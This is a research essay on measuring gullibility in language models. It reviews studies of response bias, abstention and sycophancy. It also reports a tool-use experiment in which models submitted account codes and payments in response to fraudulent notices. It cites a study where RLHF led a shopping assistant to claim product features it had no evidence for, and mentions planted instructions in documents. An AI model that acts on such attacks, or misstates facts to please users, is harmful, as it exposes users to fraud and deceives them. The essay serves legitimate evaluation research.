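In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treated each of 56 models as one respondent. They used 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk, and compared the models with large human samples. Their method compares forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". A respondent who favours high numbers will agree with both.

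If *F* is the average rating of the forward items, *R* the average of the reverse items and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = *m* + ½(*F* − *R*)

bias = ½(*F* + *R*) − *m*.

The same calculation would work for ratings of nonsense. Suppose a model rates a set of nonsense sentences 4.0 on average for how meaningful they are and, in separate conversations, 3.4 for how meaningless they are. On a scale from 1 to 5, its receptivity is 3 + ½(4.0 − 3.4) = 3.3 and its bias is ½(4.0 + 3.4) − 3 = 0.7. Its tendency to give high numbers therefore accounts for 0.7 of the 1.0 point between its rating of 4.0 and the midpoint of 3.

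The correlation ρ between *F* and *R* across respondents shows whether trait or bias dominates. The share of systematic variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among people, a bias share of 9 per cent, and +.68 among models, a share of 84 per cent. Across five personality traits, the share was 9 to 16 per cent among people and 81 to 90 per cent among models.

This result undermines the use of Cronbach's alpha for models. On scales with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas were between .85 and .96, which would normally count as good or excellent. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. All the BSR's nonsense items are scored in the same direction, so a high alpha among models would be no evidence that the items measure a shared trait.

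Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk rather than nonsense, and 46 of their models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but still more biased than the average person. The exact percentages may therefore not apply when leading models take the BSR. But such a bias would produce the pattern Herrera-Berg and colleagues found in GPT-4, which tended to rate nonsense, quotations and mundane statements all higher than people did.

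*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) offers a partly different explanation for why models' scores on unrelated questionnaires move together. Across 50 models and 45 questionnaires, a single component accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in scores. Models at one end of this component were more likely to agree with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to give socially desirable answers. Models therefore differed in how they responded to content, not only to numbers. However, the six item properties that human raters judged explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

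The BSR's instructions mention "how people experience the profound", so a model trained not to claim experiences might give low ratings for that reason and look sceptical. Asking how meaningful a sentence is, instead of how profound it feels, would reduce this risk.

Models reproduce more of the human pattern when they have a particular person to imitate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer workplace questionnaires as those employees. The models generally got the direction of relationships between traits right, but their answers were too uniform. For ten models, the factor structure on a work engagement scale matched the human one no better than chance. A statistical procedure with no language model, fitted to other employees' answers, did as well overall as the best model. Getting the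 directions right shows that models have learned something about how people answer, but not that they have the traits themselves.

### Different wordings and different methods

A trait should persist when the tester rephrases the question. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), people's scores hardly changed between versions of the same questionnaire. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the version makes no difference, ranged from .88 to .94. The four models in the study were generally less consistent.

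Paraphrases for such a check have to carry the same information, as "How meaningful is this sentence?" and "How much meaning does this sentence have?" do. A prompt that warns about pseudo-profound nonsense doesn't count as a paraphrase, because a sensible respondent would change its answers after reading the warning.

Consistent scores are much easier to get across repeated runs than across different methods. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models thirty times. The models' scores were almost identical between sets of runs (*r* of at least .965), and all five factors had alphas of .93 or more. But the models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on items that described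 a scenario and offered four possible reactions (average *r* = −.07).

Contreras also compared the models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. The models answered twenty ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies for the same five traits. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was only .09. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, it was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

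A BSR rating is a judgment about a sentence rather than a self-description, so it may be closer to behaviour than these scores were. A tester can test this by giving the same models sentences to rate and nonsensical questions to answer, then checking whether the models that discriminate well in one task also do so in the other.

Model judges are a poor substitute for people when checking models' self-descriptions. On a trait that Contreras calls responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings by model judges but at only .18 with human ratings of the same models. The difference is only just significant and comes from 25 models, but it suggests that two model-based measures can agree because both reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

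### Separating credulity from general ability

Two tests of credulity might also give similar results because more capable models do better on both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, examines this problem in ordinary benchmarks. It uses the results of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to recognising sarcasm.

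The standard factor model is

**x** = **Lf** + **e**.

Here **x** is the list of one model's scores, **f** its unobserved capabilities, **L** the loadings (how much each score depends on each capability), and **e** the part of each score specific to its benchmark. When Kearns fitted this model with five factors, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the five explained. That factor was also related to parameter count (*R*² = .47), so it may largely have measured model size.

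Kearns made two changes. The first lets size influence each capability directly:

**f** = **w** log *n* + **u**,

where *n* is the number of parameters, **w** the effect of size on each capability, and **u** the part that size does not predict. The other change allows for the fact that scores cannot rise in a straight line forever. If *c* is the score that guessing would earn, each score *x* becomes

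*y* = log[(*x* − *c*) / (1 − *x*)],

apart from constants that only shift and stretch the scale. On a task with two options, *c* is .5. An improvement from .75 to .90 raises *y* by 1.39, and an improvement from .90 to .95 raises it by another 0.81, so gains count for more near the top.

With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the explained variation. Transforming the scores without including size gave nearly the same result (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the transformation was mostly responsible for removing the misleading dominant factor, although Kearns credits the new model. Including size did improve two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity. The new model also predicted scores better than a rival method on 12 of 19 unseen tasks, but the average improvement was far from significant (*p* = .64).

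The practical lesson for a credulity test holds even if the thesis overstates its own advance. In an invented example, models' ability to tell nonsense from sense correlates at .60 between a rating task and a question task, which looks like good convergent evidence. But each also correlates at .70 with general ability. Holding ability constant leaves

(.60 − .70 × .70) / (1 − .70²) ≈ .22.

With 30 models, a partial correlation of .22 could easily be due to chance. Companies often keep the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, so the tester would need to measure those models' ability with unrelated benchmarks instead.

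Models detect nonsense partly through ability, as people do partly through reflectiveness. Controlling for ability shows whether the test measures anything else, but the part of the score that ability doesn't explain is not a purer measure of gullibility.

### Separating credulity from training policy

When a model notices that a question is faulty but answers it anyway, the habit may come from its training. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, show that developers can easily change it. They trained Qwen3 reasoning models to imitate copies of themselves that were instructed to abstain when appropriate. Ten small updates on a single arithmetic problem improved abstention on seven benchmarks, including some in history and science, without harming the models' ability to detect missing premises.

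If ten updates can change a pushback score without changing what a model detects, the score partly reflects training policy. One way to measure that policy's effect is to compare direct checks with ordinary requests, as *Pushback in a Haystack* does.

Extreme policies can make a score uninterpretable. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts a safeguard from clinical psychology. Personality inventories for patients include validity scales, which show whether someone has exaggerated problems, hidden them or answered without regard to content. Psychologists check these scales before interpreting anything else. Cacioli had 20 models answer 524 items. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right.

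The indices can be applied to a credulity test if accepting nonsense is treated as the equivalent of keeping a wrong answer, and rejecting a sound item as the equivalent of withdrawing a right answer.

| Index | Cacioli's definition | Counterpart in a credulity test | What a high value would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers kept | Share of nonsense accepted | Accepting everything |
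| K | Share of wrong answers bet on | Share of nonsense accepted with confidence | Accepting everything |
| F | Share of answers withdrawn on items where at least 85% of models keep theirs | Share of widely accepted sound items rejected | Doubting everything |
| Fp | Share of right answers withdrawn | Share of all sound items rejected | Doubting everything |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers withdrawn | Rejection rate for sound items minus the rate for nonsense | Judging backwards |
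| TRIN | Share of the more common response | The same | Either fixed habit |

Cacioli checked the indices on eight artificial response policies. L flagged the policy that kept every answer, and Fp flagged the one that withdrew every answer. But a policy that kept 80 per cent of answers at random passed. Measuring sensitivity would detect it, because random choices give a *d′* of 0.

If the test includes sound items, most of these indices add little to the hit and false-alarm rates. L is 1 minus the hit rate, Fp is the false-alarm rate, and RBS is the false-alarm rate minus the hit rate. The imaginary Model B, which objected to 95 per cent of nonsensical questions and 60 per cent of sound ones, would exceed Cacioli's Fp limit of .50. TRIN is useful only if the test has similar numbers of sound and nonsensical items, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time should keep nearly all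 its answers.

Another problem with the L index is that Cacioli's scheme treats results as invalid when the value is .95 or more. In a credulity test, a model that accepts 95 per cent of the nonsense might just be extremely gullible, and discarding its results would exclude the kind of model the test is meant to find. Asking the model directly whether each question makes sense would show whether it was gullible or only following a policy of answering.

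Four of the 20 models failed the screening, among them DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cacioli reports that these four models' decisions carried little information about whether their answers were right, while the other models' decisions were usually informative. This is weaker support than it seems, because three of the four failed for having an RBS above zero, and with yes-or-no decisions a positive RBS is the same thing as a negative correlation between keeping an answer and being right.

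### Human confounds and their counterparts in models

**Lenient rating.** A model that favours high numbers resembles a generous human rater, and one that pushes back on everything resembles a harsh rater. Correcting for leniency in people usually adjusts a score that already reflects the trait, but if the results of Meyer and colleagues extend to nonsense, the same correction would remove most of the differences between models. The biases of the models they tested were also less consistent between questionnaires and behavioural tasks than within either, so a tester cannot measure leniency in ratings and subtract it from a pushback score.

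**Reflectiveness.** The obvious counterpart to human reflectiveness is the reasoning budget, the amount of working a model may write before it answers. But a larger budget only guarantees more text, while reflection in people includes doubting the first answer. When researchers raised the budget of one reasoning model in *AbstentionBench*, its accuracy improved, but its abstention on unanswerable questions stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and attributed their poor abstention to reasoning training.

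Reasoning training can also have opposite effects on different models. In Cacioli's data, Qwen's reasoning model kept 97 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary version. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95 per cent of its right answers, compared with 9 per cent for the related V3.2. The table of R1's paired decisions covers only 248 of the 524 items, so missing replies may have distorted its figures. More reasoning also often failed to help on BullshitBench. A tester should vary the reasoning setting as a test condition rather than treat it as a measure of how reflective a model is.

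**Ideology.** The direct counterpart of a person's ideology is a model's political slant. Earlier work cited by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that GPT-3.5 mainly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans. But political questionnaires are as open to response bias as personality tests, and no one seems to have tested whether a model's slant predicts how it rates nonsense. The developer's training choices are a more plausible influence. In Cacioli's study, all four Gemini models kept more than 90 per cent of their wrong answers, while three OpenAI models kept roughly 70 per cent.

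Models from the same developer can still score very differently. Plisiecki and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro were far apart on the study's main component, as were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The analogy with ideology also fails statistically, because two models from one company may share most of their data and training, while two conservatives have separate histories. Ten versions of Claude are therefore much weaker evidence than ten unrelated models.

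**Familiarity.** Some of Pennycook's participants knew of Deepak Chopra, and he could analyse the rest separately. A tester may not be able to exclude the models trained on text about the BSR, because that may be all of them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* shows that the risk comes mainly from models recognising what items measure and being able to adjust their answers, rather than from reciting items. The 21 models were nearly perfect at identifying which trait an item measured, but when asked to reproduce items by number, they came no closer to the originals on average than a generic description of the trait would. Given a target score, GPT-5 missed it by an average of only 0.1 points, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

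Familiarity with a style of writing may change people's taste for it, but a model may also have learned the scoring key. Using new sentences does little to help if the model can identify the type of test, which is a reason to include questions that look like ordinary requests.

### A worked design

The following test would take about 6,000 replies from each model. All the items are new, and the tester keeps them offline.

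| Part | Items | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 40 nonsense sentences and 40 meaningful ones with the same vocabulary | "How meaningful is this?" and, in a separate conversation, "How meaningless is this?" |
| Questions | 60 nonsensical questions and 60 sound ones that seem equally odd | The question alone, as a user would ask it |
| Direct check | The same 120 questions | "Does this question make sense?" |

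Each prompt has three paraphrases, and the model answers each one five times, always in a new conversation. Several people who know the relevant subjects first confirm that the nonsense items have no agreed meaning and that the sound items do. A few hundred people then take the rating part, so that the tester can compare the correlations between items in their ratings with those in the model's.

The tester reports sensitivity and response bias separately. In the rating part, each sentence's forward rating *F* and reverse rating *R* give a trait value, 3 + ½(*F* − *R*). Sensitivity is the AUC, which measures how well these values separate meaningful sentences from nonsense, and bias is the average of ½(*F* + *R*) − 3. In the question part, sensitivity is *d′* and bias is *c*. An objection counts as a hit only if it identifies the actual fault. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*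 likewise scores a model's reasons separately from its abstentions. People grade a sample of replies to check the model judge.

Five runs reduce the noise from sampling, but they do not replace a larger set of questions. With 60 questions of each kind, *d′* would still have a standard error of about 0.35 for a model that objects to 90 per cent of the nonsense questions and 5 per cent of the sound ones.

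The study needs about 45 models from at least a dozen developers, and their scores on unrelated benchmarks to measure general ability. The tester repeats the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. If forward and reverse ratings of the nonsense correlate positively across models, bias dominates the ratings, and they cannot measure receptivity without correction.

The strongest evidence against the construct would be a correlation of about zero between the AUC from the ratings and the *d′* from the questions, after controlling for general ability. With 45 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −.30 to .30, which would rule out more than a modest relationship if both scores were reliable. The two tasks would then have no trait in common beyond ability, and each score should take the name of its task, such as "nonsense rating" or "objection to bad premises",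 instead of "gullibility".

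## Testing whether gullibility scores predict other failures

A gullibility score is more useful if it predicts mistakes outside the test. In people, BSR scores are related to believing fake news and misjudging one's own performance. Nobody seems to have tested whether language models that accept nonsense are also more likely to fail in other ways. The closest evidence comes from models that rated a message's credibility and then had a chance to act on the message.

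### What the human scale predicts

In *Who falls for fake news?*, Pennycook and Rand recruited 1,606 people on Mechanical Turk for three studies. Participants took the BSR and rated the accuracy of headlines that looked like Facebook posts. The first study used only fake headlines, and the other two added real ones as controls. The table shows how BSR scores correlated with participants' answers, which the researchers had reduced to yes or no. The sharing rows leave out people who said they would never share political news.

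| Outcome | Study 2 (402 people) | Study 3 (801 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging fake headlines accurate | .21 | .23 |
| Judging real headlines accurate | .06 (not significant) | .09 |
| Telling real headlines from fake | −.13 | −.12 |
| Willingness to share fake headlines | .23 | .30 |
| Willingness to share real headlines | .11 (not significant) | .28 |

BSR scores account for only 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in belief in fake headlines, and less than 2 per cent of the variation in the ability to tell real headlines from fake.

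Leniency does not explain the whole relationship. Pennycook and Rand used regression to control for belief in real headlines and ratings of motivational quotations. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the BSR still believed fake headlines more, by .14 standard deviations in Study 2 and .23 in Study 3. Wishful thinking is not a good explanation either. In Study 3, BSR scores correlated at .23 with belief in fake headlines that went against participants' politics and at .17 with belief in those that suited them.

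In Study 1, 402 people also took an overclaiming questionnaire with thirty names and terms, six of them invented. Using factor analysis, Pennycook and Rand found a single factor behind BSR scores, overclaiming, belief in fake headlines and poor cognitive reflection. They call it reflexive open-mindedness, a readiness to accept claims without examining them. They report that it explained 95 per cent of the variance, which must mean the variance that the four measures share. The squared loadings imply that it explained about a third of the total variance, so most of the variance in each measure is specific to that measure.

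The results for sharing are harder to interpret. People with higher BSR scores were more willing to share fake headlines, but in Study 3 they were about equally willing to share real ones. Participants also reported only what they would share, and they did so just after judging whether each headline was accurate. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that asking about accuracy may make people reflect more than they otherwise would.

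*Bullshit receptivity associated with poorer metacognitive accuracy and illusory feelings of success* (Hedrih, 2023) describes how Tim George and Marta Mielicki tested a different kind of error, misjudging one's own performance. In their first study, 100 people predicted how well they would do on word puzzles and then attempted them. Each puzzle asked for a word that links several others, as "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", but some had no solution. People with low BSR scores predicted their performance fairly well, while high scorers' predictions were no better than guesses. High scorers also had trouble telling which puzzles were solvable. When asked to think of new uses for an object, they came up with fewer ideas than other people but overrated their own creativity.

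A second study of 100 people used verbal analogies and a memory task. BSR scores were unrelated to performance on either, and George and Mielicki limit their conclusion about inaccurate predictions to the creative tasks. This would make sense if the habit of seeing connections that aren't there causes both high BSR scores and inaccurate predictions. Hedrih gives no effect sizes. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be significant, and even a correlation of .30 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of .11 to .47.

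All these outcomes come from surveys or short tasks. Researchers came closer to everyday behaviour when they sent simulated phishing emails to psychology students, but they were testing the Gullibility Scale rather than the BSR. No one seems to have checked whether people who find nonsense profound click on more phishing links or lose more money to scams.

### Credibility ratings and harmful actions

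In the tool experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, the seven-point credibility rating came just before the user's request, in the same conversation. The simulated tools could submit web forms, make payments, send messages and update a calendar. One user asked the model to submit an account number and a one-time code through a form on a bank's supposed website. The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the model made a complete tool call that contained the harmful details.

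The table shows how often each model acted on the 196 false notices and on their legitimate counterparts. The models rated each notice first, except in the column headed "No rating".

| Model | False: no rating | False: rating first | False: rated 3 or lower | False: forewarned | Legitimate | Legitimate: forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
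| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

In four of the five models, the ratings did predict harmful actions, with each extra point of credibility multiplying the odds by between 2.3 and 16.9, depending on the model. If a model acted on 20 per cent of the notices with a certain rating, the smallest multiplier would imply that it acted on 37 per cent of those rated one point higher, and the largest would imply 81 per cent. The exception was presumably Qwen3-14B, which acted on nearly every notice, so there was little variation to predict.

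Some of this predictive power may come from mixing two kinds of notice. Of the 196 notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments, as familiar scams do, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed schedule or location. Gemini acted on none of the scam-like notices but on 48 per cent of the logistics notices, although it gave the latter an average credibility rating of only 1.70. The four other models acted on 93 to 99 per cent of the logistics notices, and their ratings did not significantly predict which ones they acted on. However, they acted on so many that there was little variation for even a good predictor to explain.

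Acting on a doubtful notice is not always gullible, because a model usually can't check a changed meeting place from inside the conversation and the user has explicitly asked for the action. To find out how much the request mattered, Kanaan and colleagues had users forward a notice with the relevant details and ask the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54 per cent of their previous level. Among notices that the models had rated 3 or lower, the share they acted on fell from 67 to 27 per cent. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. Obedience to the user therefore explains much of the belief-action gap, but the models still acted on some notices they distrusted when nobody had told them to.

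In another experiment, the researchers lowered the ratings by adding spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to 395 messages, without changing what the messages claimed or requested. The average credibility rating fell by 0.96 points, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Even when a model rated one of these rewritten messages 1 or 2, it took the harmful action 65 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than a correlation that the rating has little effect on the action, because the researchers changed the rating themselves.

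### How the test changes the behaviour

Asking for a rating also reduced harmful actions. Without that question, they rose by an average of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 18), with a rise of 27 points for notices about passwords and payments and 7 points for those about logistics. Pennycook and Rand raised the same concern about asking people whether headlines are accurate. Testers who want to know how an assistant will behave in ordinary use should therefore collect ratings and actions in separate conversations.

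The forewarning told models that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are often used for fraud, and told them to verify such claims through an official channel. Compared with an unrelated message, it significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. It also improved how well all five models' credibility ratings separated false notices from legitimate ones, raising the AUC by .02 to .20.

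Unlike their ratings, the models' actions did not become more selective. The *d′* for their actions fell from about 1.1 to 0.7 for Llama, from 1.4 to 1.1 for Gemma-2-9B and from 1.7 to 1.4 for Gemma-2-27B, much as it did for Gemini. Each of these drops could be due to chance, partly because *d′* is imprecise when a rate is close to 100 per cent. But none of the four models showed the improvement a tester would expect from its ratings.

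Training on the actions worked better. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 legitimate ones paired with the correct action. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checked claims and scam text messages. Harmful actions fell from 78 to 27 per cent for Llama and from 87 to 16 per cent for Gemma. When the researchers left out the rating question, the rates rose to 71 and 44 per cent, so testing only with that question would have greatly overestimated the trained models' safety.

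### Whether accepting nonsense goes with producing it

In people, susceptibility to bullshit seems to go with at least one kind of bullshitting. *It turns out you can bullshit a bullshitter after all* (Young, 2021) reports that Littrell's group found that people who more often bullshit to impress or persuade others are also more susceptible to bullshit themselves. *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters*, from PsyPost, gives the sample as 826 people in Canada and the United States. The first of the three studies covered pseudo-profound nonsense, scientific nonsense and fake news, with genuine items of each kind as controls.

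For language models, *Machine Bullshit* measures production in Frankfurt's sense, as indifference to truth. Its Bullshit Index compares a model's explicit claims with the probability it assigns to their being true when answering a multiple-choice question. If *p* is that probability and *y* is 1 when the model claims a statement is true and 0 when it claims the opposite, then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|.

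If a model assigns probabilities of .9, .8, .2 and .1 to four statements and claims that only the first two are true, the correlation is .99 and the index is .01. If it claims that only the first and third are true, the correlation is .14 and the index is .86. A model that always claimed the opposite of what its probabilities indicate would also score close to 0, because the index measures indifference to truth rather than lying.

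In the main experiment, a Llama model recommended products in an online shop. Before RLHF, it claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 21 per cent of cases where it had no information about the feature, and in 12 per cent of cases where it had information that the feature was missing. After RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, these figures rose to 85 and 68 per cent, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's estimates of what was true had not deteriorated in the same way, so it had mainly stopped reporting them.

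This resembles the belief-action gap, since in both cases a model's judgment only weakly affects what it does next. But *Machine Bullshit* did not test whether the same models accepted more nonsense from other people. Its index also applies only to statements that can be true or false, and it is unclear what a probability of truth would mean for "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena".

The project also counted vaguer faults, including empty rhetoric and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Instructing models to reason step by step increased both. For GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 21 percentage points and paltering by 11.5. People's agreement on such faults was low (Krippendorff's alpha of .03 to .18), so noisy labels alone could make these counts correlate weakly with any other score.

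The Llama-2 comparison by Herrera-Berg and colleagues cannot show whether gullibility scores predict other failures, because the version with RLHF rated every kind of statement more highly. A proper test would count the empty rhetoric one model writes and measure how well it separates nonsense from meaningful sentences, both before and after the same training.

### Other failures in language models

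No one seems to have published a correlation, across models, between accepting nonsense and any of four failures it might predict: sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence), fabricating facts, answering questions with false premises, and obeying instructions planted in documents.

Some of the four failures are more likely than others to be related to accepting nonsense. False-premise errors should correlate with a BullshitBench score almost by definition, because each BullshitBench question contains a bad premise. Fabrication also overlaps with accepting nonsense, because a model that explains how to apply a nonexistent framework has both accepted the question and invented the content. But a model could be excellent at spotting nonsense and still obey a planted instruction such as "Forward this file to the address below." That instruction is clear, and the model's mistake is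 about whose instructions to follow.

*PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier sycophancy benchmark, Syco-bench, whose separate tests include taking the user's side in a dispute and accepting a user's delusions. Scores on the different tests correlated at less than .3. If forms of sycophancy are this weakly related, a nonsense score may predict one and miss the others. *H-Neurons* (2025) instead treats accepting false premises, following misleading context, sycophancy and complying with harmful requests as forms of over-compliance, and scores them all on a common "compliance rate". That is a reasonable hypothesis, but using the same measure for each behaviour does not show that the scores are correlated.

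*The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models and found that some failures tend to occur together somewhat. Sycophancy correlated at .40 with failures of truthfulness and at .36 with failures to refuse properly, and those two kinds of failure correlated at .32 with each other. Because the audit covered one company's models, it doesn't establish whether the same failures occur together across developers, whose training methods differ more.

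Accepting a user's premises can also predict a later failure in the same conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) followed six models through simulated conversations with troubled users. When the user was delusional, the longer a model had gone without challenging the user's premises, the less it intervened to protect the user once there was a risk of harm (*r* = −.44). When the user was distressed but not delusional, longer acceptance went with slightly more intervention (*r* = .26). Accepting what a distressed person says about their life is often right, so a gullibility score that treats acceptance the same way in both settings will predict poorly.

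Results for individual models also suggest that a model can push back on nonsense at a high rate and still be swayed by a plausible wrong argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems along with a user's wrong answer and a justification for it. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at solving the problems unaided, but both became highly vulnerable when the justification came from another model's mistaken solution. Yet a Qwen 3.5 model had scored far higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on BullshitBench, which measures pushback on nonsense. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two models, and the Qwen 3.5 model tested on BullshitBench may not be the Plus version.

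A relationship found in one model may also not hold in another. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 small models play characters and tested whether more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation was .80 for Granite 3.3 2B, .01 for Qwen 3 0.6B and −.29 for Yi 6B.

### Controlling for ability

Two failures can correlate across models just because both become rarer as models improve. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score images of fantasy characters. Sycophancy fell with the logarithm of model size (*r* = −.96), and so did a measure of bluffing, though not significantly (*r* = −.74). If size were the only link between the two failures, they would still correlate at about .96 × .74, or .71. A tester who did not know the models' sizes could easily mistake that correlation for evidence of a shared trait.

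*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared six languages within each model and found that models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages in which they were more accurate. For Llama, the correlation was .82 on one set of questions and .83 on another. A tester therefore has to measure ability and estimate its effect, because assuming that better models are less gullible could lead the tester to adjust for ability in the wrong direction.

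If sycophancy and accepting nonsense correlate at .40 across models, and each correlates at −.50 with general ability, then holding ability constant halves the correlation between them to .20. The smaller correlation might still be useful, but establishing it would take far more models.

### How many models a test needs

The experiment by Kanaan and colleagues included too few models to establish whether more credulous models do more harm. Across the five models, the correlation between average credibility ratings and rates of harmful action is about .85, calculated from the published averages. But its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −.14 to .99, and two of the five models belong to the same family, Gemma.

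To find such an interval, a researcher first converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)].

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of independent models. To get a 95% confidence interval, the researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from *z* and converts the results back to correlations. For *r* = .40, 30 models give an interval of .05 to .66, while eight give −.42 to .86. The interval from 30 models suggests a positive relationship of unknown strength, but the one from eight is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

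Detecting a true correlation of .40 four times out of five takes about 47 independent models. For the .20 that remained after controlling for ability, it takes about 195. Public leaderboards list that many models, but most are relatives of one another. If each developer contributes *m* models, the effective number is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ show how similar models from the same developer are on the two scores, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. Thirty models from six developers, five from each, with a similarity of .8 on both scores, carry about as much information as eight independent models. The interval of .05 to .66 would then be far too narrow, and −.42 to .86 would be nearer the truth.

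It would help to report the correlation between gullibility scores and other failures both within each developer's models and between developers. A correlation that appears only between developers may reflect a few companies' training policies. One that appears only within developers may arise because each company's newer models are better at everything, so the analysis should include release date as well as ability.

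The outcome measure needs controls as much as the nonsense test does. SycEval, a benchmark described in *PARROT*, separates cases where a user's objection moves a model from a right answer to a wrong one from cases where it moves the model from wrong to right. Models changed their answers about 58 per cent of the time, mostly from wrong to right. If every change of answer counted as sycophancy, a model that rarely changed its answers would look honest, and a nonsense score that mainly reflected how readily a model objects would seem to predict honesty.

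The outcome must also be distinct from the gullibility score. Ashita Orbis found that a model's agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BullshitBench correlated at .965 with its own BullshitBench score. Orbis points out that Claude got full marks on most questions, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as scoring well. A milder form of this problem arises when the same model judge grades both the nonsense test and the outcome. Testing several relationships at once creates a separate problem. A tester who compares three nonsense scores with four failures makes twelve comparisons. If these were independent and no relationships existed, the tester would still have a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level, so the tester should name the main comparison in advance.

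An experiment can get around the shortage of independent models. If nonsense detection is trainable, as Arena infers, a tester could train two copies of a model for the same length of time, one to object to nonsensical questions and the other only to answer sound ones. If sycophancy or fabrication then falls only in the first copy, learning to reject nonsense probably caused the change. Repeating the experiment on several unrelated models would show how general the effect is.

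The second copy matters because training can change behaviour in ways unrelated to its subject. Kanaan and colleagues trained their comparison models only on legitimate requests, and the rate of harmful actions on real attacks rose from 78 to 97 per cent for Llama and from 87 to 99 per cent for Gemma. Each experiment also needs several training runs. When the researchers left out the rating question, Llama's improvement over its comparison model varied so much across three runs that the confidence interval included zero.
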